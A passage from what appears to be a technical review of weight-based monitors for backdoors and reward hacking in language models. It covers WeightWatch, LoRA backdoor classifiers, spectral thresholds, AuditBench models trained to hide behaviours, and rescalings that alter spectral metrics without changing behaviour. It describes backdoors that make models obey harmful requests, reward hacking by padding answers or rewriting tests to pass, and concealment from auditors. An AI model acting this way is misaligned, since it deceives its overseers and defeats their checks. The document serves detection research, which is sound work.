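An obvious remedy is to subtract the starting weights, which dominate the final ones, and examine only the change from tuning. A small change can be hard to see in the final spectrum because no singular value can move by more than the spectral norm of that change. Suppose a layer's singular values run up to 20 and tuning adds a ΔW with a spectral norm of 0.1. Every singular value then stays within 0.1 of its old value, and alpha hardly changes, even if ΔW encodes only a harmful habit. The same habit would be visible in the spectrum of ΔW because the much larger starting weights would no longer obscure it.

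### From the weight change to a set of directions

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) used this idea to build a monitor called WeightWatch (distinct from Martin's WeightWatcher). It uses activations, the lists of numbers a model computes internally for each token, or piece of text. For an activation a entering a layer, the tuned layer's output differs from the original layer's by ΔW·a. This difference is a combination of ΔW's output directions, and those with the largest singular values can contribute the most. Zhong and Raghunathan claim that these leading directions correspond to the behaviours that tuning introduced.

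The method has four steps:

1. Compute ΔW for the two matrices in each layer that write directly into the model's running state: the output matrix of the attention block and the last matrix of the feed-forward block.
2. Decompose each ΔW and keep the 20 output directions with the largest singular values, which makes 40 directions per layer.
3. Run the tuned model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activation. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles.)
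4. Flag any later input on which a token falls outside a recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

The chance of a false alarm has a simple upper bound. Each of n ordinary inputs has a 1/n chance of having the highest value on a given direction, and the same chance of having the lowest. With t directions, the chance that the nth input sets a new high or low on at least one of them is therefore at most 2t/n, which is 4 per cent for 1,000 directions and 50,000 inputs.

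### What the monitor caught

Most of the tests used models with backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a secret trigger appears in the prompt. In these tests, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. Other tests used models that had undergone "unlearning", which is tuning meant to remove knowledge of a topic, such as Harry Potter or dangerous biology. In those tests, the monitor had to flag questions about the removed topic.

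| How the model acquired the behaviour | Relevant inputs flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor through a low-rank adapter (five trigger types) | 67–100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Backdoor through full fine-tuning (three trigger types) | 56–99% | 1.0% |
| Backdoor through poisoned RLHF (average of five models) | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Unlearning (three methods) | 36–95% | 0.7–1.8% |

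The poisoned RLHF models are the closest to preference tuning. An attacker had corrupted the human feedback, and PPO then trained the models to obey harmful requests that contained the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan also tested a cruder monitor that measured only how far each activation had moved from the starting model's. At a 2 per cent false-alarm rate, it detected between 12 and 97 per cent of the triggered prompts, depending on the model. Ordinary safety training had also moved the activations, and WeightWatch could separate this movement from the backdoor's because it tracks each direction separately instead of measuring a single distance. In one of these models, a direction that cleanly picked out the triggered prompts was only the twelfth largest in its matrix, so the spectral norm or stable rank of that ΔW would have revealed little about it.

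Zhong and Raghunathan also repeated the procedure on these five models' tuned weights without subtracting the starting weights. The monitor caught 100 per cent of triggered prompts in two models, 45 and 43 per cent in two others and 7 per cent in the last, with false alarms at about 10 per cent. In the worst case it did no better than flagging inputs at random. With subtraction, it caught at least 99 per cent in every model, with false alarms below 1 per cent. This is good evidence for preferring ΔW, although the comparison concerns singular directions and does not test summaries of the eigenvalues such as alpha.

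Results were much less stable across the checkpoints of a single run. In one fully fine-tuned model whose trigger had two parts, the monitor caught 92, 42, 46, 100 and 100 per cent of cases at steps 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500. In another run of the same kind, it caught 12, 8, 79, 17 and 41 per cent. The models learned the backdoors at around step 250, so some of the misses came after that point. A developer who checked only one late checkpoint could easily have missed the second backdoor.

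### The point at which it needs prompts

WeightWatch gets its directions from the weights alone, but it monitors the model by comparing activations with those directions, so it still has to run the model on some input. It does save a good deal of work, since nobody has to grade answers or supply examples of the bad behaviour.

The method does need ordinary conversations in which the bad behaviour is rare, because anything that appears during calibration becomes part of the normal range. The adapter with the lowest detection rate, 67 per cent, had "2024" and "OpenAI" among its triggers, and Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the low rate to how common those words are in everyday conversations. When they trained a replacement with rarer triggers, the share of cases flagged from the prompt alone rose from 27 to 53 per cent, but the share flagged by the end of the answer rose only to 70 per cent,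 so common trigger words explain only part of the problem.

This is a serious limitation for detecting reward hacking. A backdoor is inactive in ordinary conversation, but a model that has learned to flatter its users will flatter them there too, so calibration would treat the flattery as normal.

Zhong and Raghunathan also describe a way to look for common behaviours. They ran instruction-tuned versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama on a million conversations and read those that scored highest or lowest on each direction. Many involved marketing plans, attempts to bypass safety training or, unexpectedly, prompts for the image generator Midjourney. OLMo's developers have published its tuning data, and the unusual topics appear there. The leading directions of ΔW therefore contain information about what a model learned during tuning, but someone still has to read the conversations and decide whether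 a topic is a problem.

In *Weight-diff SVD for LLM Monitoring*, Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that the approach is coarse. It assumes that singular directions are the right units of analysis, and it cannot handle superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has directions, so several features share a direction.

### Classifying adapters without running them

Other researchers use ΔW without running the model. They study low-rank adapters (LoRA), which reduce the memory needed for fine-tuning by freezing the original matrix and training two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is ΔW. If B has 16 columns, ΔW has at most 16 non-zero singular values.

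In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) computed five statistics for each of the four attention matrices in one layer: the largest singular value, the overall size of ΔW, the largest value's share of all the singular values, their entropy (how evenly they are spread) and the kurtosis of the entries (how far a few entries stand out). For each of three model families, they trained a classifier on 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters, which then sorted 50 harmless and 50 backdoored adapters it had not seen without a mistake.

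The shape of the spectrum was more informative than its scale. Used alone, the overall size of ΔW had an average AUC of 0.57 to 0.61, while the leading value's share had 0.75 to 0.83. But Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues warn that a high value can suggest a backdoor in one model family and a low value can suggest it in another, so they computed these AUCs without regard to direction. Thresholds therefore don't carry over between model families, and each new one needs its own labelled adapters.

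In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), by contrast, simple measures of size perfectly separated backdoored adapters from clean ones. The two results may differ because of how the adapters were made. If backdoored adapters train for longer or on more data than clean ones, size will distinguish them regardless of what they have learned.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues could sometimes identify the hidden behaviour itself by translating the leading output direction of one Llama matrix into the words it makes more likely. When 5 per cent of the training examples were poisoned, a token from the backdoor's output, "HACKED", ranked about fifth on average. At 1 per cent, it was usually missing from the top 20. The method works because the backdoor always produces the same output. Flattery has no fixed wording, so its direction would be harder to recognize in a list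 of words.

### A threshold for seeing a signal in noise

Classifiers like these need labelled examples of the failure. Gupta (2026), in *The Spectral Geometry of Misalignment*, asks whether the spectrum of ΔW could reveal a misaligned objective without any. The argument treats the weight change as a sum,

ΔW = N + S

where N is noise, with independent entries of variance σ², and S is a signal made of r patterns, each tying one input direction to one output direction. Let the layer have p rows and q columns, with q no larger than p (otherwise transpose it), and let γ = q/p be its aspect ratio. A pattern with singular value β has strength θ = β²/(pσ²).

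By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the eigenvalues of NᵀN/p end at σ²(1 + √γ)². Adding one pattern moves the leading eigenvalue to

σ²(1 + θ)(1 + γ/θ)

if θ exceeds √γ. If θ is √γ or less, the leading eigenvalue stays at the noise edge and the pattern is invisible in the spectrum. This sharp change is the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition, and it is the source of the threshold of 0.9 in the earlier example of a pattern added to a noise matrix.

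Gupta then fixes the total strength τ, the sum of all the θs, and varies the number of patterns that share it. If they share it equally, each has strength τ/r, so the signal is visible only if

r < τ/√γ

In a 4,096-by-4,096 attention matrix, γ is 1. With τ = 4, the limit is 4, and the noise edge is at 4σ².

| Number of patterns sharing τ = 4 | Strength of each | Leading eigenvalue | Squared overlap of the leading direction with the signal |
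|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6.25σ² | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.50σ² | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 4.08σ² | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.00σ² (the noise edge) | 0 |

The last column shows how well the leading singular direction recovers the hidden one. A developer could steer the model along the recovered direction to find out what that direction does, though this too requires running the model.

For an 11,008-by-4,096 feed-forward matrix, γ is 0.37 and the limit rises to about 6.6, so a signal shared equally by up to six patterns is still detectable. In both layers, a signal with τ = 4 makes up only about a thousandth of the sum of squared entries in ΔW, so in theory the test is extremely sensitive to concentrated changes.

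That sensitivity also makes false alarms likely. Gupta calibrates the test either with the Tracy–Widom law, which describes how the largest eigenvalue of a noise matrix fluctuates, or by shuffling the entries of ΔW, much as WeightWatcher does when it looks for traps. Both methods control how often pure noise triggers an alarm. But a harmless update that has taught the model something isn't pure noise, so it will also trigger an alarm if enough of its strength lies in one direction.

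The result therefore separates misaligned updates from benign ones, provided the misaligned updates are concentrated in a few directions and benign updates of the same overall size are spread over many. Gupta says that the whole approach rests on this hypothesis and that it is untested. The supporting evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly. A rank-one adapter is enough to cause it, which shows that a single direction can produce misalignment. It doesn't show that unrestricted training would use only one direction, and it provides no evidence about benign updates.

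Gupta proposes to test the hypothesis by comparing each suspect model with a benign control, trained from the same starting weights by the same recipe, with its weight update rescaled to the same size. For reward hacking, the control would need a reward that the model did not exploit, and a developer who was sure of having such a reward would have little need for the monitor.

### Whether harmless updates are diffuse

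Studies of ordinary training give a partial answer, mostly unfavourable to the hypothesis. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) decomposed ΔW for models trained to solve mathematics problems. They kept only the leading direction of each matrix, scaled it up to the size of the full update and added it to the starting model. In models trained with reinforcement learning, this one direction recovered on average about 99 per cent of the fully trained model's performance. A model trained to play a simple form of poker gave a similar result, winning 62 per cent of its games with the leading direction alone and 65 per cent with the full update.

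They also compared training methods:

| Training method | Average size of the update | Leading direction's share of that size | Accuracy with the leading direction alone, relative to the full update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| Distillation on the model's own answers | 1.46 | 10.5% | 56% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 62% |
| Reinforcement learning (DAPO, a relative of GRPO) | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% |

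In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of pure noise, the leading direction's share would be about 3 per cent. Eigenvalues scale with the square of the singular values, so a share of 7.7 per cent means the leading eigenvalue is roughly six times the noise edge, and a share of 19.3 per cent means it is nearly forty times the edge. If these averages are typical of individual layers, all four kinds of ordinary training would trigger Gupta's alarm.

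The table shows that a leading direction above the noise is normal, and that the signal is strongest in reinforcement learning, where a reward-hacking monitor would have to work. This is not the comparison Gupta asks for, because the updates differ enormously in size and none of the models was known to be misaligned. A misaligned update could still be more concentrated than a benign one of equal size.

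Concentration also changes during healthy training. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) tracked the leading singular value as a share of the sum of all singular values. This share rose early in RLVR training and was larger with adapters than with full fine-tuning. A monitor that flags rising concentration would therefore raise a false alarm early in a normal run.

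Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, traced this concentration to GRPO's subtraction of the group's average reward. They trained rank-16 adapters on eight models and measured effective rank, roughly the number of directions that share the update. Under GRPO, effective rank fell at every learning rate. Under supervised fine-tuning, it rose after about 25 steps at the intermediate learning rates, which also worked best for models that benefited from such tuning. The researchers then changed one component at a time, and the difference appeared when they introduced the subtraction.

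Suppose a model writes eight answers to a problem and six are correct. Without subtracting the mean reward, each correct answer has a weight of 1 in training and each wrong one has a weight of 0. Subtracting the mean changes these weights to 0.25 and −0.75. They now sum to zero across the eight answers, so most of what the answers have in common cancels out. In the mathematical model that Liu and colleagues analyse, this reduces how much gradient noise spreads the update over many directions. A concentrated spectrum may therefore result from the use of GRPO, regardless of what the model learned.

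There is also a more general reason to expect both good and bad updates to be concentrated. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of an error signal and an input, δxᵀ, which has rank one. A sum of such products stays close to rank one if the inputs are nearly the same, as with a fixed backdoor trigger, or if the error signals are nearly the same, because the shared δ factors out: δx₁ᵀ + δx₂ᵀ = δ(x₁ + x₂)ᵀ. This would explain how a network could store a rule such as "agree with the user" as compactly as a useful skill.

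### What lies beyond the leading direction

Gupta's model also assumes that the rest of ΔW resembles random noise. But in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) found that in ordinary RLVR, one large singular value is followed by a long, heavy tail that holds nearly all of the update's energy (the sum of its squared singular values). The tail declines smoothly and looks much the same across layers and models, which they take as a sign that training produces it systematically. Gupta's fallback for noise of other shapes loses the simple formula, and it keeps a sharp threshold only if the bulk of the spectrum ends in a suitable edge.

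The tail may matter more to reward hacking than the leading direction does. Ye and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO runs with runs in which, every 10 steps, they discarded the tail and kept only the leading direction of ΔW. The second set earned clearly lower training rewards but scored almost as well on test problems. The tail appears to have been raising the training reward without a matching gain on new problems, which they call implicit reward overfitting. This is not the same as reward hacking, and the experiment covered only two models, but a monitor should find this kind of gap between reward and outcome. Here the gap came from the tail, which Gupta's test would not examine.

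The tail can also be useful. When Ye and colleagues reduced finished RLVR models to their leading directions, most scored lower on general knowledge, instruction-following and safety tests. One model's safety score fell from 77.4 to 73.2. A monitor could not treat either energy in the tail or a strong leading direction as a sign of damage.

Adapters cannot settle the question, because their designers choose the rank in advance. A rank-16 adapter changes a weight matrix in at most 16 directions, whatever it teaches, and its spectrum has no bulk of noise from which to distinguish a signal. Gupta therefore requires full fine-tuning for the test. The spectrum within those 16 directions can still vary, as the backdoor classifiers show, but the classifiers' success doesn't confirm the threshold.

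### Auditing models by their leading directions

A last use of ΔW is to isolate a hidden behaviour so that an auditor can ask about it. AuditBench is a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, all built with adapters and trained not to confess. Auditors examined one adapter closely and found that most of its ΔW matrices had stable ranks between 1 and 2. They guessed that the leading direction held the hidden behaviour and that weaker directions held the training against confession. So they kept only the leading direction of each ΔW, asked the resulting model 15 questions and had GPT-5 propose ten possible behaviours from its answers. An audit succeeded if one of the ten was right.

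The success rate was 85 to 98 per cent for models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but 18 to 38 per cent for models that learned it from conversations demonstrating it. The auditors suggest that models trained on descriptions are better able to report what they do. The weight changes of the models trained on demonstrations were also less concentrated. Reward hacking is closer to learning from demonstrations, since a model learns it by acting and being rewarded for what scores well.

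The auditors also tried a model that other researchers had trained to exploit 52 known biases of reward models, such as a preference for needless decimals ("15.0 push-ups"). Its weight changes had much higher stable ranks than those of the AuditBench models. The audit identified none of the biases with one direction per matrix and only three with either two or three directions, although with three, GPT-5's output also indicated that reward models were possibly involved. In this model, many small exploits had produced a more diffuse update than a single hidden quirk, which is the opposite of what a test for concentrated signals would need.

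## The case that weights alone cannot reveal reward hacking

Martin and Mahoney judge a model by its final weights, and Gupta judges it by the change from its starting weights, but both approaches assume that the answer is somewhere in the weights. A sceptic can reply that it isn't. Whether a model has hacked its reward depends partly on what its developers wanted, and the weights hold no record of that. The argument runs as follows:

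1. Whether a model has hacked its reward depends on its behaviour, the proxy reward and the intended objective.
2. The same weights can be a hack under one objective and a success under another.
3. A function of the weights gives the same verdict in both cases.
4. Therefore no function of the weights is right in both cases.

The argument depends on its claims about what reward hacking is and whether one model can be both a hack and a success. Its other premise, that a function gives equal outputs for equal inputs, is undisputed.

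### Reward hacking as a relation

Skalse and colleagues define hackability for a pair of rewards. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the total rewards that a policy π can expect under each of them. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then raises one reward and lowers the other. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values the three rooms equally, but the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. A robot that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen has a proxy reward of 0 and a value of 2 to the owner. If training makes it clean only the attic, the proxy reward rises to 1 and the owner's value falls to 1. The same robot would be a success if the owner cared only about the attic.

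Other definitions also depend on the true reward. *Correlated Proxies*, for example, requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour. Under that definition, a model trained on the exact opposite of what people want has a bad objective, but its behaviour does not count as reward hacking.

### One model, two groups of users

Answer length is a case where both verdicts can be correct for the same model. Wang and colleagues say the most common form of reward hacking is exploiting writing style, especially length. Raters find complex answers hard to assess and may take length as a sign of thoroughness. The reward model learns this preference, and the policy then learns to pad its answers.

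Suppose that tuning against such a reward model lengthens a model's average answer from 200 words to 600. Students who want every step explained are now satisfied 70 per cent of the time, up from 50, while engineers who want a single command to paste are satisfied 30 per cent of the time, down from 50. The tuning worked if the developers built the model for students, but the model hacked its reward if they built it for engineers.

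The two cases have the same starting weights, tuned weights, proxy and training prompts, so alpha, ΔW and every singular direction are also the same. A detector that uses only the weights therefore gives the model the same score in both cases, and its AUC across them is 0.5. Its verdict is wrong about the students if it flags the model and wrong about the engineers if it doesn't.

*Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes overlong, repetitive answers as reward hacking by DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, DPO made the answers of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model about 70 per cent longer, but the model's win rate, corrected for length, also rose from 2.5 to 9.7 per cent. Here too, people could disagree about whether the model was hacked or improved, depending on whether they need short answers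 or care about the corrected win rate.

The argument also applies to the model's answers, since a complete record of them would be identical for the students and the engineers. Held-out evaluations can tell the cases apart because the judge supplies the objective, and a student and an engineer grade the same answer differently.

### What a spectrum leaves out

Even a developer who understood every weight would face this problem. Spectral metrics have a further one, because they discard much of what the weights contain. Consider two matrices:

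A = [[3, 0], [0, 1]] and B = [[0, 1], [3, 0]]

A and B both have singular values of 3 and 1, so no function of the singular values can distinguish them, including the spectral norm (3) and the stable rank (1.11). But A turns the input (1, 0) into (3, 0), and B turns it into (0, 3). Suppose that this input represents "the user has said something false", that (3, 0) makes the model more likely to agree, and that (0, 3) makes it more likely to correct the user. Tuning would then have taught the model to flatter if ΔW were A, and to correct the user if ΔW were B.

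The singular directions do distinguish them, so this objection applies to alpha and Gupta's threshold but not to WeightWatch, which keeps the directions. Someone using WeightWatch still has to find out which output stands for agreement.

Real networks don't have to store what they learn in their singular values. In *Reparameterized LLM Training via Orthogonal Equivalence Transformation*, Qiu, Buchholz and colleagues (2025) trained language models while holding the singular values almost exactly at their random starting values. Their method, POET, writes each matrix as R·W₀·P, where W₀ is random and frozen, and trains only the rotations R and P. At 1.3 billion parameters, it reached a perplexity of 13.70, against 14.73 for the standard optimizer, AdamW. The researchers also set every singular value to 1 in a 60-million-parameter model, so that its spectrum contained no information. That model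 reached 27.29, only slightly worse than AdamW's 26.68.

The result also holds at a larger scale. In *POET-X* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 12.05, compared with 12.69 for AdamW and 11.45 for Muon, a newer optimizer. A metric of learning based on these models' spectra would give roughly the same result before and after training.

Preference tuning can work in a similar way. Yang and colleagues' remedy for reward hacking in DPO mainly rotates the weights, although it also lets their magnitudes change. It raised the Mistral model's length-corrected win rate to 11.4 per cent. These special training methods show that behaviour can change with little or no change in the spectrum, but not how often that happens in ordinary tuning.

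### Changing the spectrum without changing the model

The converse also holds: a network's spectra can change while its behaviour stays exactly the same. Take a two-layer network

f(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x)

where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z). Multiplying W₁ by c and dividing W₂ by c therefore leaves every output unchanged. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this fact against the theory that networks generalize well when small changes to their weights barely affect the loss. They showed that rescaling could make many measures of this flatness almost arbitrarily bad without affecting a single prediction.

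*Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) describes how each hidden neuron can also have its own factor c, which multiplies the neuron's incoming weights and divides its outgoing weights. The table starts from a network in which W₁ is the matrix A above and W₂ is the identity matrix. All three versions compute the same function.

| Metric for the first layer | Original network | W₁ multiplied by 10, W₂ divided by 10 | First neuron: incoming weights divided by 3, outgoing multiplied by 3 |
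|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 3 and 1 | 30 and 10 | 1 and 1 |
| Spectral norm | 3 | 30 | 1 |
| Log₁₀ of largest eigenvalue | 0.95 | 2.95 | 0 |
| Stable rank | 1.11 | 1.11 | 2 |

Rescaling a whole layer changes the spectral norm and weighted alpha but not stable rank or alpha. Multiplying the first layer of a two-layer network by 10 and dividing the second by 10 changes the network's weighted alpha by α₁ − α₂, which is an increase of 1 if the alphas are 4 and 3. Using a factor of 1/10 instead lowers it by 1.

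Rescaling single neurons changes alpha too. In the earlier worked example, doubling a layer's largest eigenvalue improved its alpha from 3.10 to 2.63. If each eigenvalue belongs to one neuron, multiplying the strongest neuron's incoming weights by √2 and dividing its outgoing weights by √2 produces the same improvement without changing the network's answers.

Today's language models rarely use plain ReLU layers, but their weights can also be rescaled without changing what the model computes. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, lists the pairs of matrices for which this works exactly. Attention compares tokens through the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the product unchanged. The same kind of rescaling works for the value and output matrices, and for two of the three matrices in the gated feed-forward layers (SwiGLU)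 of Llama-style models. Each channel in these feed-forward layers can have its own scaling factor, according to *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026).

Subtracting the starting weights doesn't remove the problem. If someone multiplies a query matrix by 1.1 and divides the key matrix by 1.1, the query matrix's ΔW is a tenth of the original matrix, with a spectrum of the same shape. Gupta's test would probably find a strong signal in a model whose behaviour had not changed.

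Kim partly fixes this by rescaling each pair until its two matrices have the same overall size, so that all versions differing only by such a factor take the same standard form. An examiner could do this before computing any metric, but it would not undo changes to single channels, which need their own correction. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) therefore treats insensitivity to rescaling as desirable in a metric but not as proof that the metric is sound.

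### Why a detector might still work

None of this rules out a useful detector, which needs a reliable correlate of reward hacking but not a definition of it. For example, if 95 per cent of the deployments a developer cares about serve people who dislike padding, then treating detected padding as reward hacking is correct in 95 per cent of them. Skalse and colleagues also write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and they make no assumption about which policies training will reach.

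Yang and colleagues offer one candidate for such a correlate, hyperspherical energy, which measures how closely the weight vectors of a layer's neurons cluster. It can be computed without prompts, but it depends on the angles between neurons, so it is not a spectral metric. In the layers they examined, it fell during supervised fine-tuning and rose during DPO, and it rose further when they weakened the KL penalty. However, a weaker penalty also lets the model move further from its starting point, so the energy may only reflect that distance.

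How far a policy moves during training would be a poor correlate of reward hacking on its own, because a good correlate has to reflect what changed in the model as well as how much. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a policy can move a long way in directions where the proxy is accurate, or move slightly and reach a nearby exploit. For example, if the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, choosing answers by the proxy cannot systematically lower the true reward, however hard one optimizes.

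A correlate can also stop predicting reward hacking once people act on it, even if nobody trains against it. A developer who picks checkpoints by alpha will favour those with healthy values, including any that hack the reward without affecting alpha. The risk is smaller if developers use an unusual value only as a reason to evaluate the model more closely.

Defenders of spectral metrics can also point out that gradient training produces only some of the possible sets of weights. Nobody expects ordinary training to swap the rows of a matrix or multiply a layer by ten. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) examined eight public checkpoints and found that balancing their paired matrices took factors of only 0.837 to 1.077, which would change any singular value by less than 20 per cent. Kim takes the imbalance as a warning about measurements based on gradients, but the narrow range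 is reassuring for spectral metrics. Rescaling is a greater danger for outsiders who download a finished model, because some compression methods deliberately shift scale from one matrix to another.

The scale of the weights can even carry information that a model's current answers don't. In one of Kim's experiments, rescaling the matrix pairs of a 124-million-parameter model barely changed its loss when training resumed, but its final perplexity was 3.78 points worse than that of an unmodified run. Two models that behave identically may therefore learn differently with further training, and their spectra could reveal the difference.

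This is a strong answer to the constructed examples, but it doesn't help with the students and the engineers, because training did reach those weights and they are the same in both cases.

The developer's knowledge helps more. A developer knows the reward and the training data, and usually has some idea of what the users want. The reward and the data are the same whether the users are students or engineers, so knowing them cannot settle whether the model is reward hacking, but knowing who the users are can. A developer who knows that engineers dislike long answers could look for a direction in ΔW that promotes length, but counting the words in a few dozen answers would be easier. Weight metrics would be most valuable for exploits that nobody anticipated, but the developer has the least knowledge to add in those cases.

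Whether a behavior counts as reward hacking depends on the objective more often for some kinds of failure than for others. Users differ on the length and tone they prefer and on how much they want a model to agree with them. But hardly any developer wants a coding agent that rewrites a test so that it always passes, a hack that Wang and colleagues describe. For failures like this, it is true that the same weights could be a success under another objective, but this matters little in practice.

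Judgments about general ability depend even less on the choice of objective. A model that can no longer multiply is worse for almost everyone, though some losses of ability are intended, as when developers deliberately remove dangerous knowledge. The weights also determine how the model responds to any arithmetic problem, so in principle the full weights are enough to determine whether it can still multiply. But the matrices A and B show that the singular values alone may not be enough.

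### The question that remains open

No number computed from weights can identify reward hacking for every reward and every objective. But for a single model family, training recipe, proxy and stated objective, researchers can still test whether some function of the starting and tuned weights separates checkpoints where true quality is falling from those where it is still rising.

A fair test would use runs that were not used to calibrate the metric. It would compare hacked runs with clean ones matched for training length and update size, much as Gupta proposes. The metric would also have to outperform signals that are easier to compute, such as KL divergence and the overall size of ΔW. A positive result for length or agreement would apply only to the objective the researchers used to label the runs, while a positive result for test tampering or lost ability could apply much more widely.

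## How much preference tuning and reinforcement learning alter the spectrum

Alpha and the other metrics of a model's full weights can reveal damage only if tuning changes the singular values. The positions first differ on whether it does. If reinforcement learning reshaped the spectrum, an examiner could look for reward hacking in the final weights. Otherwise, the spectrum of those weights mostly reflects pre-training. Most measurements so far show that the singular values barely change.

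### Spectra before and after tuning

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared weight matrices before and after tuning in three families of public models. The first is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model given supervised fine-tuning and then RLVR. The second is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from its R1 reasoning model and other researchers then trained with reinforcement learning for more than 3,000 steps. The third is a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a supervised version and a reinforcement-learning version that perform equally well at mathematics.

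Their main measure is the normalized spectral shift,

‖σ(W₊) − σ(W₀)‖ / ‖σ(W₀)‖

where σ(W) is the list of a matrix's singular values, and W₀ and W₊ are the matrix before and after tuning. If singular values of 3 and 4 become 3.03 and 4.04, the shift is 0.05/5, or 1 per cent. They also measured how far the leading singular directions had turned.

After RLVR, the singular value curves almost matched the starting model's, and the leading directions had rotated only slightly. Supervised fine-tuning shifted the singular values and rotated the directions much more. The plots for the 8-billion-parameter model show the largest rotation and the spectral shift for every layer, but the singular values for only one example layer.

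Only two of the models had undergone preference tuning. Both are versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, one trained with DPO and the other with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. Their spectra also stayed nearly identical to the starting model's, but the evidence is weaker. For these two and for six models trained to act as agents, Zhu and colleagues plot only the attention output matrix of the second block, so a change in another layer would not appear.

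*GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026), a broader study, examined all seven weight matrices in every layer for 12 chains of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, trained using supervised fine-tuning, DPO, PPO, GRPO and several other methods. The cosine similarity between the singular values before and after each stage was always above 0.9999, even for supervised fine-tuning.

A cosine similarity of 0.9999 rules out a large change in the shape of the spectrum, but not a smaller change that could still affect alpha. Cosine similarity ignores any change that multiplies all the singular values by the same factor, and a value of 0.9999 still allows the rest of the change to reach 1.4 per cent of the spectrum's Euclidean norm.

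### Exact drift over 3,000 updates

*ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) measures the drift more precisely. It shares a lead author with *The Path Not Taken* and analyzes the same 3,000-update run, so the two papers are not fully independent. *ISO* proves that ‖σ(W₊) − σ(W₀)‖ is exactly the distance from the tuned matrix W₊ to the nearest matrix with the same singular values as the starting matrix W₀. We can then compare that distance with the size of the weights or of the whole update.

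| Training | Change in singular values, relative to the size of the weights | Part of the update that alters singular values, relative to a random update |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR, 1.5 billion parameters, over 3,000 updates | about 0.01% | 1.02–1.35 |
| RLVR, 4 billion parameters, up to update 190 | below 0.002% | around 1 |
| RLVR, 14 billion parameters | about 0.0006% | 1.9 |
| Supervised distillation from the same 14-billion-parameter base | about 1% in most matrices, up to 40% in the attention output | 873 |

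In the longest run, the change in the singular values was 0.01 per cent of the size of the weights but only 3 per cent of the size of the update, so the update was about a third of one per cent of the size of the weights. In the 4-billion-parameter run, the researchers measured a checkpoint every 10 updates and found a small drift each time, so the spectrum is unlikely to have moved a long way and come back.

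The last column corrects for something that is easy to miss. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has almost 17 million entries but only 4,096 singular values. For a small update, the k-th singular value changes by about

u_kᵀ ΔW v_k

where u_k and v_k are its output and input directions. Only 4,096 independent kinds of change therefore affect the spectrum, and a random update has, on average, 1/4,096 of its squared size in them. In terms of length, this is one part in 64, or 1.6 per cent.

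RLVR scored close to 1 on this scale, so a random update of the same size would have changed the spectrum almost as little. *The Path Not Taken* had argued that a pretrained model's geometry steers RLVR into directions that preserve the spectrum. The correction in *ISO* doesn't change the measurements, but it removes much of the reason to think that RLVR avoids changing singular values. For monitoring, this means that a nearly unchanged spectrum is not a sign of careful or healthy training.

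### Why such small movements are expected

As noted earlier, no singular value can move by more than the spectral norm of the update, ‖ΔW‖₂:

|σ_k(W₀ + ΔW) − σ_k(W₀)| ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂

Adding ΔW changes the largest singular value by at most ‖ΔW‖₂, because it changes the length of the output by at most that much for any input of length 1. The squared changes in all the singular values add up to at most the sum of the squared entries of ΔW.

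It remains to explain why ΔW is small. Zhu and colleagues start from the KL divergence between the policy before and after one step. For a small change Δ in the weights, this is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F, the Fisher information, describes how strongly each direction of change alters the output probabilities. If every direction that training uses has a strength of at least μ, a step with a KL divergence of K satisfies approximately

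‖ΔW‖₂ ≤ √(2K/μ)

and no singular value can move further than that in the step. The limit that PPO puts on each step keeps K small, even without a penalty for leaving the starting model.

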